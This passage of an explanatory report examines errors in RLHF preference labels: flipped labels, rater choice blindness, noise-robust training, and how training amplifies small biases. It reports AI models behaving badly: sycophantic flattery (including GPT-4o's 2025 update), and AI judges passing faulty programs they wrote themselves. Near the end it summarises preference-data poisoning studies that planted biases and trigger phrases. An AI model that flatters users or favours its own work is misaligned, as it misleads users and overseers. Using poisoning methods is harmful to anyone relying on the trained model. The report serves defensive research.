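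*PaTaRM* (2025) tested a reward model that reasons in text before it gives a score. The model performed best with 10% to 20% of labels flipped, which the paper attributes to mild noise breaking up superficial patterns. An ordinary reward model, like Wu's, got steadily worse as more labels were flipped.

Wu used a best-of-n test to see whether the damage would reach a chatbot's answers. Another model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Wu then scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The gain over a random answer shrank as the share of flipped labels grew and disappeared at 50%. Yet each corrupted reward model's scores for its own picks rose as it chose from more answers, so a developer relying on those scores would think the selection was working.

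Losing all gain at 50% is unsurprising, because those labels contain no information. The test measures agreement with Wu's uncorrupted reward model, and no person judged the answers. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, where the model being trained keeps adapting to the reward model's mistakes.

### Errors on close pairs

Raters are most likely to make mistakes when two answers are similar in quality, so Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the smaller model's preferences on 40% of test pairs. Flipping those with the largest margins left the signal largely intact and changed the model's preferences on 23% of test pairs.

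This is hard to reconcile with an earlier study of the same dataset. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins for each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average contradicted the recorded label. Reward models trained only on the fifth of pairs with the lowest average margins did worse than chance, and reversing those pairs' labels improved performance. Reward models learned almost nothing from pairs with margins near zero.

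If that is right, reversing Wu's lowest-margin pairs should have done little harm, or even some good, whether "lowest" means closest to zero or most strongly negative. Gao and colleagues also did not find that errors concentrated on close pairs did noticeably more damage than random flips at the same overall rate.

One possible explanation is that Gao and colleagues' simulated raters chose almost at random on close pairs, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group. A model learns little from near-random labels, but consistently reversed labels teach it the opposite preference. Hurried raters who guess on hard questions are probably more like the simulated raters. Wu's result may apply more to raters who share a misunderstanding and consistently get the same close calls wrong.

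Reward models can lose accuracy when labeling errors depend on the pair being compared. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) varied the chance of a flipped label from pair to pair, and the accuracy of all the standard methods it tested fell sharply as flips increased. The tolerance for errors that Shen and colleagues reported is therefore safest to assume when errors occur at random across pairs.

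### Would raters notice a wrong label?

Wu also tested people for choice blindness, the failure to notice when a system records the opposite of what they chose. Fifty people on Prolific each picked the better answer in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked them to justify the choice. They raised no objection to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

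One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with Venus. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not the share of wrong labels in a real dataset, because Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen and left their original choices unchanged. Not every participant who stayed silent accepted the swap. Only 42 justifications (21%) clearly defended the swapped answer, while 69 matched the answer the person had really chosen and 71 were too vague to match either. The swap was also harder to spot than it would be on many rating platforms, because the page didn't show the two answers side by side.

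Still, the experiment suggests that asking raters to confirm their labels is a poor way to find errors that software or a reviewer introduced later. Wu mentions a real case in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI-written ratings, where a scoring bug went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Each additional party that handles the labels after the rater could introduce such an error.

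### Training that allows for wrong labels

If a developer knows the share of flipped labels, e, it can calculate the original preference share, p, from the observed share, p′: p = (p′ − e)/(1 − 2e). With an observed share of 68% and 20% of labels flipped, this recovers the original 80%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into reward model training and DPO.

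The correction weakens the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's scores. If a reward model scores B three points above A but the label marks A as better, ordinary training pushes the margin towards A with a gradient of 0.95. Training that assumes 20% of labels are flipped reduces this gradient to 0.12, because it treats the label as probably wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the method on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the resulting answer to one from the starting model. For the reward models, the resulting answer was the highest-scoring of 20.

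| Model and method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected reward model | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, ordinary reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, corrected reward model | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected DPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

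The correction helped in every row, and it helped most where many labels were flipped. The ordinary reward models differed considerably in how well they tolerated flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the Llama model lost less than two points, while the Qwen model lost almost eight.

In practice, nobody knows the true share of flipped labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that a developer can safely overestimate this share, but their proof assumes that careful raters would always agree. If 80% of raters prefer A, 20% prefer B and no labels are flipped, a developer who corrects for 20% flips will calculate a unanimous preference for A and erase a real minority opinion.

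Estimates of how many labels are wrong differ widely, even for one dataset. For HH-RLHF, Wu suggests 10% to 15%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software that flagged 39% of the labels as suspect. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that about 25% contradicted their ten reward models. All of these methods can count an unusual opinion as an error.

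### Looking for the individual mistakes

Another approach is to estimate which labels are wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each label a weight. Training uses a label at full strength if its weight is one, ignores it at one half, and reverses it at zero. Every label starts at one, and its weight falls if the model's predictions come to strongly contradict it.

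They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on nearly 20,000 pairs and compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, before any were flipped. A score of 50% therefore means that the two models did equally well.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
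| A rival correction, PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| A separate weight for each label | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing did worse than no correction. The two more elaborate methods did well, but apparently not because they found the flipped labels. The method of Luo and colleagues flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels and performed just as well. Both methods beat ordinary training slightly even when no flips were added.

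Having only one label per pair limits how accurately any such method can identify flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped labels were equally common, even someone who knew the true reward margin, d, would misjudge whether a label was flipped at least 1/(1 + exp(|d|)) of the time. This minimum error rate is 20% for a margin of 1.39 and 40% for a margin of 0.4, compared with 50% for guessing.

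Raters who mark how much better an answer is give the developer more information than raters who only pick the better one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on labels from a seven-point scale. Moving labels by one step made almost no difference to the model's accuracy, even when they moved every label. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones made no difference either, though this reverses only about one label in ten. They measured the effect mainly by accuracy, so they could have missed smaller margins here too.

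Gao and colleagues tried discarding doubtful pairs. This did not help with random flips, which were equally common among clear and close pairs. It did help when the errors fell mainly on close pairs, even after the researchers had discarded more than half of the data. But they identified doubtful pairs using the same reward model that defined the right answers, which a real developer would not have.

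### Corrections and consistent mistakes

The corrections help much less when errors favor one kind of answer. In a simulation with known preferences, Luo and colleagues compared random label flips with flips that depended on a feature unrelated to quality. They measured the total error, which includes margins of the wrong size, and the error in direction, which reflects whether the model gives weight to the right qualities.

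| Type of flips and error | Ordinary training | With weights | With the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, total error | 0.632 | 0.381 | 0.162 |
| Random flips, direction | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| Flips tied to a feature, total error | 0.666 | 0.526 | 0.167 |
| Flips tied to a feature, direction | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |

The weights mostly restored the size of the margins when the flips were random. When the flips were tied to a feature, ordinary training learned a much worse direction, and the weights corrected little of that error.

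*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports more success with one such error. The researchers flipped labels according to the length of the answers, to favor shorter ones. Their method gives less weight to pairs whose margins are sensitive to small changes in the model, and it outperformed other noise-resistant methods. They tested only one bias, which they had created themselves.

Pan and colleagues' method discards labels that disagree with the labels of similar answers. After the researchers flipped some labels in NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset, the method reduced a reward model's squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. When they used a reward model trained this way to train a chatbot, the chatbot's score on one safety test rose modestly, from 0.727 to 0.745. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors are as consistent as real preferences. For example, if hurried raters all reward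 confident answers, similar answers will have similar wrong labels, and the method will keep them.

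## Errors that lean the same way: flattery, machine preferences and deliberate poisoning

Buying more labels can outweigh random errors, but not a shared mistake that the developer can't filter out.

Suppose 10% of raters always choose the longer of two equally good answers and the rest split evenly. The longer answer then gets 45% + 10% = 55% of the labels. With 100 labels, the sampling error is about five percentage points, so the developer could easily mistake the result for an even split. With 10,000 labels, the error is half a point, and the reward model reliably learns a margin of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, in favor of length. If the 10% had guessed instead, the longer answer's share would have approached 50% and the margin zero.

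This habit rarely overturns a clear preference. If the shorter answer is better, it still wins as long as more than 56% of the other 90% of raters choose it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that averaging doesn't remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if every rater judges independently. The same deadline, for example, can push each of them towards the longer answer.

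### How training amplifies a small lean

Even a margin of 0.2 could do harm once the model trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealized description of this last step. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high scores.

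The table applies this to a model that starts out writing the long and the short answer equally often.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of long answers, 10% of raters always choose the longer | Share of long answers, 10% of raters guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 50% |

The DPO experiments by Gao and colleagues used settings equivalent to a β of 2. With much stronger training, one rater in ten could determine the length of nearly every answer. Real training only approximates this formula, and a padded answer may lose points for other reasons. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model writes the long answer, because training has little to select from if it almost never does.

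### From raters' preferences to flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes, even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then estimated how much each feature affected the crowd workers' choices. Agreement with the user was among the most predictive features, though the workers also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, which is close to the five points in the length example.

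When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results, based on pairs of answers in which one agrees with a user's false claim and the other corrects it. In their theory, the reward model will favor agreement if the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

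A few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones in this average. If 55% of raters prefer agreement on nine pairs but only 5% do on a tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11, and the reward model will favor correction.

Strong training can increase flattery even when agreeing answers score worse on average than corrections. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers then average −0.325. A model that starts by agreeing half the time will agree 49% of the time after gentle training (β = 0.5), but 61% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 2, because stronger training favors the few charming answers more heavily.

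To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made flattery more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They did not trace the scores to individual raters, so the study doesn't establish that rater bias caused the scores.

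A developer could subtract a penalty from the score of flattering answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. The same calculation gives a penalty of 0.2 points in the length example. Length is easy to measure, but penalizing flattery requires software that can detect whether an answer agrees with a claim and whether that claim is false.

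Shapira and colleagues also suggest that raters may favor agreement because they share the user's mistake. They have not tested this, but if it is true, the bias should be strongest when raters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. A rater hired through several layers of subcontractors could then judge a false claim better than the person who made it.

### How strong the preference for agreement is

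Agreeing with users is often appropriate, since many of them are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to assess whether the user's claims were valid and how strongly each answer endorsed them. They analyzed 41,783 examples from three datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred answer endorses the user more | Both equally | Preferred answer endorses the user less | Gap |
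|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where the user was right. But on invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model could also learn that agreement is good in general from the many examples with valid claims, and then favor agreement with invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the data to test this.

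For the Community Alignment dataset, raters hired through a vendor had to explain many of their choices in writing. Chatbot Arena's labels come from website visitors, with no vendor involved. The three datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the table isn't a fair test of vendors, but it doesn't support the idea that outsourced raters are especially fond of flattery.

Some sycophancy also exists before any rater is involved. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Even versions that had only learned to predict text shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, especially if the suggestion supposedly came from a professor. They mostly kept their answers when the user simply objected, but every version with further training gave in more often.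 Further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so raters' choices are only one possible cause of this change.

### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-known case of sycophancy involves ratings from users rather than from a vendor. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

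OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't say whether the main signal came from hired raters, so the account isn't evidence for or against the quality of their work.

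ChatGPT users' ratings can favor agreement even though the users have no deadline to meet or vendor to please. Users also rate answers to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the new model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because other tests looked good, including a small user trial. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could easily share the bias that OpenAI needed to detect.

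### When a chatbot makes the choice

A rater who pastes in a chatbot's choice also passes on the chatbot's biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several biases that researchers have measured in language models acting as judges, including favoring an answer because of its position, length or sentiment, or because the judge itself wrote it.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. If the platform shuffles the order of the answers for each rater, a habit of choosing the first one becomes random error. Shuffling doesn't help with biases based on length or authorship, which are properties of the answers themselves.

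It is hard to measure how much judges favor their own writing, since a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks whose results a computer can check, for example by running a test on a program. Eight of the 12 judges were clearly more likely to pass a faulty program if they had written it. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it may have made few such mistakes in total.

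In another of their experiments, on instruction following, the bias was much worse when judges compared two answers than when they checked a single answer against a list of criteria. This matters for preference pairs, where raters compare two answers.

Hiding the author's name does little to help. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than other judges did. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%. Judges also favored answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favored their own.

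The effect on a developer's data depends on where the answers come from. If both answers in a pair come from the chatbot the rater consults, its preference for its own work doesn't favor either one. But suppose a developer compares its model with a rival's, and 20% of raters paste in the choice made by the rival's chatbot. If that chatbot picks its own answer 70% of the time when the two are equally good, and the other raters split evenly, the rival's answer will get 54% of the labels, almost as strong a lean as in the length example. Training on those labels would make the developer's model sound more like the rival's.

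Chatbots may also repeat raters' own opinions back to them. Wu tested 15 language models by having them choose an answer and then challenging the choice. When calmly told that they had chosen the other answer, most models corrected the error, but under explicit social pressure the typical model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time. A rater who disputes a chatbot's verdict may therefore end up with their own first guess and a well-written justification for it.

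### How few poisoned labels can change a model

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change a model's behavior. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen company, organization or group. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to one dataset (1%) and 2,000 to another (about 5%). They also put some of the same text in the example answers the model learned to imitate.

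The attack worked in 18 of 24 attempts. In most of these, the mentions the attacker wanted became more common with each round of training towards high-scoring answers, the same amplification as in the length example. The attack produced praise more easily than criticism. The reward models remained about 72% accurate on ordinary pairs, so a developer who tested only those pairs would not have noticed the attack.

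The effect of poisoning varies widely between models. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisoned 3% of one dataset to make 22 models mention a chosen name or topic whenever the prompt contained a particular phrase. Averaged across four targets, the increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 80, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably safer. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 2% of the preference data was enough to redirect models that interpret images. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), by contrast, models trained with 10% poisoned pairs learned the planted preference but only partly applied it to new prompts.

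### Could a contractor or a vendor do it?

On a project with 10,000 contractors, each would supply about 0.01% of the labels, far less than the share in any of these experiments. But on a specialist project with 20 contractors, each would supply 5%.

The number of poisoned examples may also matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needed roughly the same number of malicious documents however large the training set was. They studied the documents from which models first learn language and found a similar pattern in later fine-tuning, but this may not carry over to preference pairs. Theoretical work cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) suggests that an attacker may need to add many poisoned pairs.

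Raters who only choose between two answers have limited influence over a model, since they can't put a company's name into either answer. Raters who also write the prompts have more influence. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), people who could only write prompts and rate the answers measurably changed a model with a few hundred examples, even when ordinary users' feedback diluted theirs. At five minutes each, one contractor could produce 500 examples in a week. Repeated prompts on one subject would probably look odd to a reviewer who read them together.

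A vendor could do more damage because it handles everyone's labels. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a hypothetical dishonest training platform whose software finds the preference pairs about hate speech and reverses their labels. When the software reversed all of these labels, one reward model's overall accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%.

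Their platform trains the model, but a vendor that only collects labels could alter them in the same way before delivery. No public evidence shows that any vendor has done this. The change could be hard to spot in overall accuracy. If a subject makes up 5% of the test pairs and accuracy on it falls from 70% to 30%, the overall figure drops by only two points. A developer can reduce this risk by testing sensitive subjects separately, with labels from its own staff. Baumgärtner and colleagues also suggest getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the example answers.

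### Replacing raters with automatic checks and AI judges

When a computer can test a program or check a proof, developers can avoid many of these problems by using its verdict instead of hiring raters to choose between answers. That verdict doesn't depend on anyone's patience, identity or taste. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model that had to pass every test misled evaluators far less often. If the reward still favors wrong answers, the tests that people wrote are at fault.

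Most questions put to chatbots have no such test, so developers use language models as judges. Account sharing and tight deadlines then no longer affect each judgement, but people often still set the standard. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Pombal and colleagues studied, AI judges apply 48,562 criteria written by people. As with Katya's checklists, a mistake in one of these criteria recurs every time a judge applies it.

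Judges can also be biased when they apply criteria written by people. On HealthBench, judges' favoritism towards their own answers changed models' scores by up to ten points. This favoritism was greater for criteria about communication or emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. Combining several judges' verdicts reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Flattery can return even without human raters when a language model writes the grading criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained small models to satisfy an AI judge that applied either these criteria or criteria for the opposite value.

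| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement from models trained on the value rather than its opposite |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The gap grew throughout training but stayed small. The researchers had also chosen the 20 values because they were likely to encourage flattery. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

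AI judges can inherit mistakes from raters too. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small model trained on human preferences to label data for a larger one. The method worked well when the human data was slightly unbalanced or noisy. But when the researchers poisoned the human data, the small model increasingly favored harmful answers and passed this preference on to the larger model.

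A judge needs checking against people even if it was never trained on preference pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their judge 27 worked examples and tested it on 398 other examples that people had labeled. It agreed with the human labels about 92% of the time, and it then assessed more than 40,000 conversations. A mistake in one of the 27 worked examples could affect thousands of those assessments.

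But a developer can label a few hundred examples without a vendor. Three of the researchers labeled 299 of the test examples themselves and discussed the cases on which they disagreed, much as OpenAI's researchers did before writing their instructions in 2020. This works if the developer's staff know the subject. A developer with no cardiologists would still have to find some, probably through a vendor.
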